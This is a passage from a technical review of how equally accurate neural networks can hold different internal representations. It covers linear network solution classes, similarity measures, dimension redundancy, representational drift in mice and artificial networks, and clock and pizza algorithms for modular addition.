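Here Pᵢ extracts the irrelevant part of the input. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, one for each relevant direction. Γ₁ is also arbitrary, as long as the readout can cancel any irrelevant information that overlaps with the relevant part. Weights from unobserved directions can take any value, and they have no effect on the training items. The formula assumes that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower.

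### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of optimal solution by what the weights minimise besides the training error, if anything. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, and the entries of the similarity matrix are inner products.

| Class | What it minimises, besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost any |
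| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden activations and the readout | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all the weights | fixed by the training data |

In the three-coordinate example, a general solution can respond to the third coordinate in any way, because the training items don't constrain that response. A least-squares solution must not respond to the third coordinate, but its hidden layer can still encode the second at any strength. Both minimum-norm classes drop the second coordinate from the hidden layer, so the first two items have identical hidden vectors and the third item has a vector of zeros.

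Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-specific* if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and *task-agnostic* if the matrix also depends on which optimal weights the network has. Rotating or reflecting the hidden layer changes the activity of each neuron without changing the matrix, so even task-specific representations are not completely fixed.

The two minimum-norm classes generally have different matrices. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the minimum representation-norm matrix is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the targets, so it depends only on the targets. The minimum weight-norm matrix is XᵀVSVᵀX, which also depends on how the inputs are coded. The two classes coincide if the inputs are *whitened*, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large on average, as in the two-item task.

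A task-specific matrix still doesn't identify the task. Suppose a network has to output (0, 1) for the first item and (1, 0) for the second, the reverse of the original task. The inner products between the targets are the same as before, so both minimum-norm solutions again give the items orthogonal vectors of length 1. The matrix shows which items have similar targets, but not what those targets are.

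### An elephant in the hidden layer

To show how much freedom the task-agnostic classes have, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns facts about 16 items arranged in a tree. Each input is a random vector of 16 numbers, which contains no information about the tree. The target has one entry for each of the tree's 31 nodes, and an entry is 1 if the item belongs under that node. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal or a bird.

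The researchers gave the network 16 hidden neurons and chose weights that make the hidden activations of the 16 items together form a picture of an elephant. This is possible because a readout can map any 16 linearly independent hidden vectors to any desired targets. To find the weights, they fitted the first layer to the picture and the second layer to the targets, then trained both layers until the error reached its minimum.

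The elephant network's similarity matrix has an obvious structure that is unrelated to the tree. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the activations look like noise, but the similarity matrix clearly shows the hierarchy because items close together in the tree have similar vectors. The minimum weight-norm matrix mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the random inputs. Visible structure in a hidden layer therefore may not come from the task, and activations that look random may still reflect the task's structure.

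### What would make a network use a task-specific representation?

Brains and artificial networks often have representations that reflect their tasks. Braun and colleagues asked whether this could be because such representations improve performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs or weights.

A network's error on any test set depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for the orthogonal and sheared networks. The training data determine this product except in input directions absent from those data. Braun and colleagues prove that a network can have the best possible response in those directions for a second dataset and still represent the training items in a task-agnostic way. A good test score is therefore not evidence that a linear network's hidden layer reflects its task.

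Robustness to input noise does not explain it either. Adding random noise ξ to the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, which again depends only on the product. The expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², so the least-squares solutions, which include task-agnostic ones, are the most robust. In the two-item task, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate gives both networks an expected squared error of 0.02.

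Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. The readout weights multiply noise in W₁, and the hidden activations multiply noise in W₂, so the error grows when either is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum. In the two-item task, this sum equals the sum of squared weights, which is 4 for the orthogonal network and 6 for the sheared one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight gives expected squared errors of about 0.040 and 0.060.

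This theorem covers only the exact minimum, and solutions close to it can still have quite different representations. In the two-item task, the smallest sum of squared weights that allows a cosine of c between the items is 4/√(1 − c²). This is about 4.6 for a cosine of 0.5, so a network can represent two unrelated items as fairly similar with only about 15% more error than the best network under small weight noise. A cosine of 0.9 would more than double the error, so selecting for robustness rules out extreme distortions much more firmly than moderate ones.

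*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) finds a similar effect in linear networks with feedback connections. Without noise, any invertible linear change to the internal state preserves performance, but noise can greatly reduce the number of good solutions.

### When the hidden layer affects later behaviour

The orthogonal and sheared networks give the same outputs until they are trained further. Suppose we add an output neuron to each network, start its weights at zero, and train only those weights by gradient descent so that it outputs 1 for the first item. In both networks the weights become (1, 0), the first item's hidden vector. For the second item, the new neuron then outputs 0 in the orthogonal network and 1 in the sheared network. The two hidden vectors overlap in the sheared network, so training on the first item carries over completely to the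 second.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained linear networks on a tree of living things, taught them a new feature of one item, and checked their predictions for the other items. Networks with task-specific representations extended the feature along the tree's branches, but networks whose hidden layers had not adapted to the task did not.

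In *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable*, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose making such differences a central object of study. They use the term "representational plurality" for internal geometries that support the same behaviour now but have different consequences for later uses, such as transfer to new tasks. One method is to withhold part of the training data and see how a network handles it.

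### What comparison scores measure

Researchers often treat a high linear predictivity or RSA score as evidence that two networks compute similar things. Braun and colleagues tested both measures using a random task with four training examples and networks with six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs. They moved the networks through the optimal solutions in a random walk of 100 steps, and compared pairs that had learned either the same function or different ones.

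Linear predictivity depended mainly on the class of solution. Scores were slightly higher on average between networks that computed the same function, but a task-agnostic hidden layer predicted other hidden layers well even when the functions differed. Among networks with the same function, scores were lowest when a task-specific layer predicted a task-agnostic one.

The result depends on how much of the input each layer keeps. With two outputs, a task-specific layer keeps only two dimensions of the input, whereas a task-agnostic layer can keep all of them. A hidden layer that keeps the whole input can predict the hidden layer of any other linear network, because both are linear functions of the same input. The small number of examples is therefore not the only cause of the result. The difference in what the layers keep also explains why the measure is asymmetric, since a layer that keeps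 the whole input can predict one that keeps only two dimensions, but not the reverse.

RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, even when both networks computed the same function throughout. Braun and colleagues note in a shorter account of this work that these scores drifted in and out of statistical significance. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but they were below 1 when a minimum representation-norm network was compared with a minimum weight-norm network for the same function. Four examples give only six distances to correlate, so the fluctuations would probably be smaller with more examples, but the matrix would still be free to vary.

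A linear readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's own output never changed. This result is relevant to the drifting brain activity in the next section.

### Handwritten digits

No comparable formula exists for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues tested experimentally whether these networks have the same freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. When training started from small random weights, the network developed a similarity matrix that grouped the images by digit.

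They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. This condition is weaker than in the linear case, where the outputs themselves stay the same, so the two networks probably compute different functions.

Braun and colleagues then applied the symmetries described earlier by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding random "nuisance" neurons with outgoing weights of zero. These changes alone gave the network a task-agnostic similarity matrix. They also changed input weights in directions that the training images never use, which preserves the outputs only for images that do not use those directions either.

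They repeated these four changes on networks trained from eight random starts and measured test error under noise. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights in unused input directions, because the noise had components in those directions. Weight noise had no extra effect on those networks, but it harmed the rescaled networks and those with nuisance or duplicate neurons more than the originals. Nuisance neurons are harmful because noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero, which lets their random activity reach the output. Duplicate neurons did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

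These results match the linear theorems, but they come only from comparing trained networks with versions the researchers altered by hand. Other solutions to the digit task could be as robust as the trained networks and still represent the images differently. The symmetries Theiss and colleagues catalogued cover networks that compute the same function, but not all the different functions that fit the same training data.

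### Which solutions does training reach?

The solution manifold contains every optimal solution, including those that no ordinary training run would produce, such as the elephant. Braun and colleagues leave open how a network would arrive at any particular solution, but note that their results are consistent with *implicit regularisation*, the tendency of gradient descent to favour some solutions over others even when all of them meet the training objective equally well. If training favours small weights or robust solutions, task-specific representations may be common in practice.

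One can partly check this for linear networks. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training, so it stays close to zero if all the weights start close to zero. Among the optimal solutions to the two-item task, it is exactly zero only for those with orthogonal item vectors of length 1. For the sheared network the matrix is [[−1, −2], [−2, 1]], so training could reach that network only from starting weights with the same value of this matrix.

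Dominé and colleagues solved the case in which the starting matrix is λ times the identity and the inputs are whitened. A component of the task with strength s then has strength √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the hidden similarity matrix after training. If a major division in the tree has strength 4 and a minor one has strength 1, the hidden layer keeps those strengths when λ = 0. When λ = −6, meaning the first layer starts with the larger weights, the strengths become 8 and 6.2, and much of the contrast between the divisions disappears. For very large negative λ, all items become equally dissimilar. Large, independent random starting weights also produced hidden layers without the tree's structure. Whether gradient descent reaches a task-specific representation therefore depends on the starting weights.

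Ordinary training adds another influence, because it estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning the identity*, using networks that learn to reproduce their input from noisy targets, a setup much like the two-item task. In the simplest case, the two layers are single numbers, w₁ and w₂, and every pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is optimal. Training quickly reached this curve, then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two points with the smallest sum of squares.

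The weights drift because noisy targets keep pushing them even after the average error has reached its minimum. To a first approximation, training with random batches and steps of finite size minimises the usual error plus a term proportional to the average squared size of these pushes. If the noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them, this term is proportional to the sum of squared weights in the identity task, so it is smaller for the orthogonal network than for the sheared one. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that training always ends at the minimum of this term, but in 16 dimensions, all 16 of their runs ended with nearly orthogonal layers after two million steps.

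In two-layer linear networks with this kind of target noise, the extra term has the same form as the expected error from equal amounts of noise in all the weights. Training with random batches therefore favours the solutions that are most robust to weight noise, even when the weights have no noise. This is a concrete mechanism for the implicit regularisation that the reply relies on, at least in linear networks.

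The mechanism can also produce similarities that the task does not require. Arditi and colleagues show that when the target noise is uneven, the favoured similarity matrix in the identity task is the square root of the noise's covariance matrix. If the errors in the two targets have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the two items have a cosine of 1/3, although their correct outputs are unrelated. As with the penalty strength in matrix factorisation, retraining with new seeds would not reveal this.

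Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, extend the analysis to deeper linear networks. Almost all pairs of optimal solutions have different similarity matrices. But if two networks both minimise the error plus the extra term, their hidden layers are the same up to rotation and scaling, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. Without random batches and finite steps, the hidden layers depend on the starting weights. With weight decay in place of the extra term, they depend on how the inputs were transformed. Two linear networks can therefore have similar hidden layers because they had the same kind of training, even though many other hidden layers would solve the task equally well.

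## Redundant and drifting codes: accuracy survives lost or reorganised dimensions

Braun and colleagues had to add duplicate neurons to their digit network by hand, but ordinary training also spreads the same information over many neurons. A layer can therefore lose many neurons, or change what they respond to, with little effect on accuracy.

### Keeping a random part of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last layer before the output, trained a new linear readout on that subset for a different image dataset, and compared its accuracy with that of a readout trained on the whole layer. In ResNet50, a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons gave an accuracy within 5% of the full layer's on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets gave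 almost the same result, so the information is spread across the layer rather than concentrated in a few neurons. Nanda and colleagues call this *diffused redundancy*.

The share of this layer's neurons that can be removed depends on the task and on the layer's width. While keeping nine-tenths of its accuracy, ResNet50 can lose 90% of these neurons on CIFAR-10, but only 50% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. When Nanda and colleagues trained a version with only eight neurons in this layer, it needed nearly all of them.

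In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six models that turn text into vectors. They deleted a random half of each vector's dimensions, repeated this with ten random draws, and scored the results on 12 classification and 14 retrieval tasks. In classification, the halved vectors kept 95% to 98% of the original score. In retrieval, which ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's, five models kept about 95% or more and the sixth kept 87%.

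Some models tolerate the loss of far more dimensions. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) cut the vectors of two large models to their first eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original, and classification accuracy hardly fell. An older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when they kept 128 of its 1,024 dimensions.

### Why a single dimension hardly matters

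Suppose a layer encodes which of two classes an input belongs to, s = +1 or s = −1. Each of its 32 neurons has activation s plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. A readout sums the activations and reports the sign of the total. Summing over k neurons multiplies the signal by k but the noise only by √k, so the readout is correct with probability Φ(√k/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

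| Neurons kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 99.77% |
| 31 | 99.73% |
| 16 | 97.7% |
| 8 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 69.1% |

Removing one neuron lowers accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, yet that neuron carries as much information as any other and gives 69% accuracy by itself. A small loss after removing a dimension therefore shows that the rest of the layer is nearly sufficient without it, not that it carried no information. If two neurons are exact copies, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, even though removing both may reduce it to chance, so a researcher who tests one neuron at a time will miss them both.

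The first 16 neurons and the last 16 do not overlap, but a readout from either half is 97.7% accurate, so the question of which neurons encode the class has no single answer. The two readouts would still disagree on about 4.4% of inputs because the noise in each half is different. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in ResNet50, where two random subsets, each containing 20% of the neurons, had a CKA similarity of about 0.8. Unlike the two halves, however, such subsets share about a fifth of their neurons by chance.

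Takeshita and colleagues doubt that redundancy explains their result. They saved a text model at successive points in its training and found that the average correlation between its dimensions did not predict how well vectors with half their dimensions removed performed. But that average stayed between roughly 0.090 and 0.095, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Redundancy also doesn't require strong correlations, since any two neurons in the example above have a correlation of only 0.2.

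Takeshita and colleagues' explanation is that many dimensions are harmful, so random deletion removes harmful and useful ones together. Deleting single dimensions of E5-large raised its average classification score in 430 of 1,024 cases, but the scores only ranged from about 0.7140 to 0.7146. If most dimensions barely matter, chance alone would make many of them look harmful. Takeshita and colleagues also report that more than 20% of one model's dimensions were harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets. If each deletion had an independent 40% chance of raising the score on each dataset, about 22% of dimensions would do so on exactly five. The evidence for a few harmful dimensions is better in E5-Mistral, where 19 had much larger effects than the rest. For the other models, redundancy seems at least as good an explanation.

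### What an average score can hide

When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes. A layer that keeps 95% of its accuracy may therefore have become nearly useless for one class of images.

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the final hidden vectors in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that chooses the next word. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen's score fell only from 0.718 to 0.709. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.766 to below 0.05, and Llama's score fell just as badly. This is probably because a worked solution takes many words, so small errors accumulate. If each of 100 words had a 97% chance of being acceptable, the whole solution would succeed about 5% of the time.

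The results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, are poor evidence that the halved vectors kept the relevant information. Both models seemed to keep at least 96% of their score, but all four halved versions scored exactly 50.07. A model that never answers would get this score, because about half of the test's questions have no answer in the text.

### Drift in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have found that neurons' responses to the same inputs can also change gradually while performance stays the same, which is called *representational drift*. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes drift from learning and forgetting, in which performance changes. It also distinguishes drift, which accumulates, from noise, which fluctuates around a fixed average.

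In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded from the piriform cortex of mice, a region that many neuroscientists had thought determines an odour's identity. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented the same odours every eight days. The strength of the neurons' responses was highly repeatable within a day, with an R² of 0.94, but R² fell to 0.52 for recordings eight days apart and 0.08 for recordings 32 days apart. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses to all the odours.

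The fraction of neurons that responded to an odour barely changed, and a linear classifier trained and tested on the same day did only modestly worse by the end. The information was still there, but its form had changed, so a classifier trained on the first day and never updated approached chance after 32 days. In one version of the test, which used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, that classifier's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.33 (chance is 0.25).

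The mice in the main experiment had no task, so that experiment could not show whether behaviour stayed stable. In five other recordings, Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept retreating from that odour throughout, although its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Either the rest of the brain keeps adjusting to the changing code or the behaviour relies on another pathway. Schoonover and colleagues question whether piriform cortex identifies odours.

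### What can stay fixed while neurons change

Suppose three neurons respond to two odours, A and B. A readout computes r₁ − r₂ and reports A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. The table shows two possible changes.

| | Response to A | Response to B | Old readout for A and B | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and −1 | A·A = 1, B·B = 1, A·B = 0 |
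| The third neuron starts responding to A | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and −1 | A·A = 2, the rest unchanged |
| The neurons exchange roles | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | −1 and 0 | unchanged |

Changing the third neuron alters the similarity matrix, but the old readout still works because it ignores that neuron. When the neurons exchange roles, the similarity matrix stays the same but the old readout fails, although a new readout, r₂ − r₃, would work perfectly. A stable similarity matrix therefore means that some readout can still separate the odours as well as before, but the existing one may not.

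*Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) describes both kinds of stability more generally. As in linear networks, similarity matrices stay the same under rotations that change every neuron's tuning. A population's activity along the directions a task uses is unaffected by changes confined to other directions. Both quantities combine many neurons, so an experimenter can often estimate them without tracking the same cells from day to day.

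Brain regions seem to differ in what they preserve as their codes drift. In the mouse hippocampus, according to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, changes over 32 days were orthogonal to the differences between contexts, so a context decoder fitted at one time still worked weeks later. In piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that a classifier trained on earlier responses failed on later ones, and that the correlations between odours moved towards the values shuffled labels would give. However, they had chosen very dissimilar odours, so there may have been little structure to preserve.

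When drift would make the old readout fail, something has to keep correcting the readout. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* compares two simulated networks after both have learned a task. In one, noisy training continues in all layers and the readout keeps realigning with the hidden layer, so the error on new data stays low. In the other, the readout is frozen while the hidden weights drift at random, and performance degrades substantially.

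### Activity that grows sparser after learning

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, asked whether drift has a direction. They simulated an agent moving along a corridor and trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to predict what the agent would see next, adding a little random noise to every weight update. The error dropped quickly and then stayed level, but they kept training for far longer.

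During this time, more and more hidden neurons stopped responding to any input. Those that remained active responded to narrower stretches of the corridor, so each was more informative about the agent's position. A researcher counting position-tuned neurons would get different answers early and late in training, although the network performed its task equally well both times.

Noise can make weights drift in a consistent direction, as the two-weight loss function L = (xy)² shows. The loss is zero wherever y = 0, whatever the value of x. Suppose the weights are at (3, 0) and noise pushes y to 0.1. The gradient is then (2xy², 2x²y) = (0.06, 1.8), so the next step mostly moves y back towards zero but also reduces x slightly. A push to −0.1 would have reduced x by the same amount. The reductions in x therefore add up over time, even though the pushes in y cancel out.

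As x shrinks, the valley around y = 0 gets flatter, and the same noise raises the loss less. In a ReLU network, a neuron that is inactive for every input is similarly insensitive to small changes in its weights. Noise in the updates therefore tends to switch neurons off. This is a form of implicit regularisation, like the slow drift towards small weights in the linear networks of the previous section.

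Ratzon and colleagues varied the task, the learning rule and the type of noise in 1,151 simulations. Nearly all the networks first learned the task quickly and then moved slowly in a consistent direction among low-error solutions. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no change after the initial learning. The direction depended on the type of noise. When the noise was in the training targets instead of the weight updates, fewer neurons switched off completely, though activity still became sparser. Once a network reaches the flattest part of the loss landscape that the noise will take it to, only undirected drift remains, in which neurons keep changing their tuning but overall sparseness stays constant.

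Ratzon and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four sets of recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in mice and rats that were new to an environment or had known it only briefly. In all four, fewer cells were active or tuned to position over time, and the average cell became more informative. In a fifth dataset, from mice that already had six to nine days of experience, both measures were steady. The model predicts this difference, but the researchers picked the four datasets because they expected the effect there, and animals also change how they move as a place becomes familiar.

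### How the learning rule affects drift

Most of these models learn a single task. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) compared four methods of training an image classifier on a sequence of tasks. After each task, they measured how the classifier represented the same images from the first task.

| Method | What it holds in place | First task's representation | Accuracy |
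|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | nothing | changes as the task is forgotten | learns new tasks, loses old ones |
| Elastic weight consolidation | weights important for old tasks | almost frozen | learns later tasks poorly |
| Learning without forgetting | the network's outputs | drifts moderately | keeps old tasks better than naive training |
| Experience replay | performance on stored old examples | drifts steadily | best overall on old and new tasks |

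With replay, the images of each class stayed together even as their vectors moved, and CKA was much more stable than the individual vectors. Later layers drifted faster than earlier ones.

Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. With replay, its accuracy stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test. But after 17 further tasks, the correlation between the old and new activity over a whole trial had fallen to 0.59. The neurons' average activity was better preserved (0.63) than the time course of their responses (0.43).

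The comparison doesn't rank the four methods by how much drift each needs, because Si and Qin did not match them for how well they learned or how far their weights moved. In a further experiment, they used only replay and added a penalty for changing the first task's representation. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but the network learned new tasks less well. Limiting drift can therefore impair new learning, at least when it is done with a direct penalty.

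### Useful, a by-product or a matter of measurement?

Some researchers think drift is useful. *Stability through plasticity* models it as random movement among weight settings that all give a perfect readout, so any benefit must come from the drift rather than from further learning. In the model, this movement leads to more robust versions of a memory. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (Aitken, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) found that drift in mouse visual cortex resembles the effect of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons to prevent overfitting. The resemblance suggests that drift may help, but doesn't show that it helped the mice.

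van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of systems that stay plastic without forgetting. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, works out one way this could happen. In the simplest case, a linear network learns to keep the input directions with the most variance and ignore the rest. Once it has learned, the update from each input is proportional to the product of the input's relevant and irrelevant parts. Inputs of only one kind cause no change, but mixed inputs keep nudging the weights, and over time the nudges rotate the representation. The rate of rotation grows with the variance and number of the irrelevant dimensions and with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. This drift serves no purpose in the model.

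Si and Qin's penalty experiment is consistent with two explanations: drift may help a network learn new tasks, or it may be a by-product of the weight changes that new learning requires. To distinguish these explanations, they suggest varying drift while keeping retention, new learning and the size of the weight changes equal. Evidence from animals complicates the by-product view. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study in which exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of an older representation, whereas Pashakhanloo's work on deep networks suggests that additional tasks speed up drift.

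Some measured drift may come from changes in behaviour. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed the same photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The viewers' gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart. Yuan and colleagues then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a viewer had looked at less and fed the dimmed photographs to a vision network. The network's activations also differed more between distant sessions, although its weights were fixed. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports drift during image viewing even in CA1, where the recorded cells had no reliable response to the images.

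Behaviour is unlikely to explain all drift. In Schoonover and colleagues' recordings, responses to odours that mice smelled every day drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones, in the same neurons and the same sessions. A general change in the animals' state, or a failure to track the cells, should have affected both. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) markedly reduced drift in CA1 by inhibiting cells in a region that feeds into it while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. Artificial networks avoid the measurement problem because an experimenter can present the same inputs at every stage of training, as Si and Qin did.

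## Modular addition: one algorithm or several

Equally accurate networks may also reach their answers by different steps. Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, has become a standard test case because the networks are small enough for researchers to try to explain the whole calculation. Researchers have still explained very similar networks differently, partly because they disagree about what counts as the same algorithm.

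The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network for this task receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and produces a score, or *logit*, for each of the p possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

### Adding angles or averaging vectors

Trained networks often place the numbers on a circle. The number a gets the vector (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the numbers go around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers lie 30° apart, as on a clock face.

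Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to continue. The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had already found in a small transformer, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one vector by those of the other:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then compares the resulting direction with the direction of each candidate answer c:

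clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others, as long as no other answer shares its place on the circle.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two vectors instead, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average has half the required angle, or points in exactly the opposite direction. Modulo 12, for example, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both equal 6, but their averages are (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The network therefore needs an operation that doubles the angle and treats opposite directions alike. Absolute values can do this. If the average is (m₁, m₂), the network can compute

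α = |m₁| − |m₂|, β = (|m₁ + m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|)/√2

Both averages in the example give α = −0.87 and β = 0, which is the direction of 6 on the circle. In general the result is only approximate, because the method relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being close to cos 2t. The error is never more than 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, as in the difference network for XOR. The scores are then approximately

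pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the length of the average vector, so the signal weakens as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

| Sum modulo 12, k = 1 | Average vector | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 = 6 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 = 6 | (0, 0.87) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 9 = 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
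| 0 + 6 = 6 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

For 3 + 9, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates and gets (1, 0), the direction of 0, so it answers correctly. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors, which cancel, so every candidate answer gets a score of zero.

### Why several frequencies help

With exact arithmetic, a clock network could compute the right answer using one frequency, but the margin would be small. Modulo 59 with k = 1, the closest wrong answers score 99.4% as high as the correct one. Adding the scores from several circles widens the margin, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the best wrong answer scores only about 65% as high as the correct one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network Neel Nanda and others studied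 used five frequencies.

Pizza networks also need several circles because each circle gives a weak signal for different pairs of numbers. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. For numbers that differ by 26, the pizza factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can supply the answer.

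No number of ordinary pizza circles is enough to compute 3 + 9 modulo 12. Odd frequencies give no signal, and even frequencies give 0 and 6 the same score. In one of their trained networks, Zhong and colleagues found a remedy that they call an *accompanying pizza*. It places the two inputs on a circle with double the frequency, averages them there, negates the average and compares the result with the answers on the original circle. At double the frequency, 3 and 9 are both at 180°, so their average is (−1, 0). Negating it gives (1, 0), the direction of 0 on the original circle.

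The accompanying circle contributes −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c). This term favours the correct answer when the inputs are opposite but counts against it when they are equal, so the accompanying circle must have less weight than the main one. At half the weight, the combined factor multiplying cos w(a + b − c) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

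### How Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for training and the rest for validation. They kept only networks with 100% validation accuracy, so networks that had learned different algorithms were equally accurate.

The architectural change was to *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much of each input's vector to pass on. In ordinary attention, these amounts depend on the inputs, so the network can multiply one input's vector by a number that depends on the other input. In constant attention, the amounts are fixed, so the network essentially adds the two vectors before its ReLU layer. Zhong and colleagues compared one network of each kind in detail.

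| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Their interpretation | pizza | clock |

*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to the first and second input vectors. A network that uses only the sum of the vectors responds identically to the same change in either one. High symmetricity is therefore evidence against the clock algorithm, but only weak evidence for the pizza algorithm, because constant attention makes high symmetricity nearly inevitable.

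*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means the score depends mainly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

Zhong and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing all but one circle from the constant-attention network's embeddings. The network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b in this test. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

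Zhong and colleagues then varied the *attention rate*, which sets the mix of constant attention (rate 0) and ordinary attention (rate 1). As the rate rose, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like measurements. Wider networks switched at a higher rate, probably because their ReLU layers did more of the computation. Architecture did not fully determine the result. After several tries, they found a very wide network with ordinary attention that had pizza-like measurements. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

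These comparisons cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the successful one-layer networks and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. The others seemed to arrange the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Why a good fit does not settle the question

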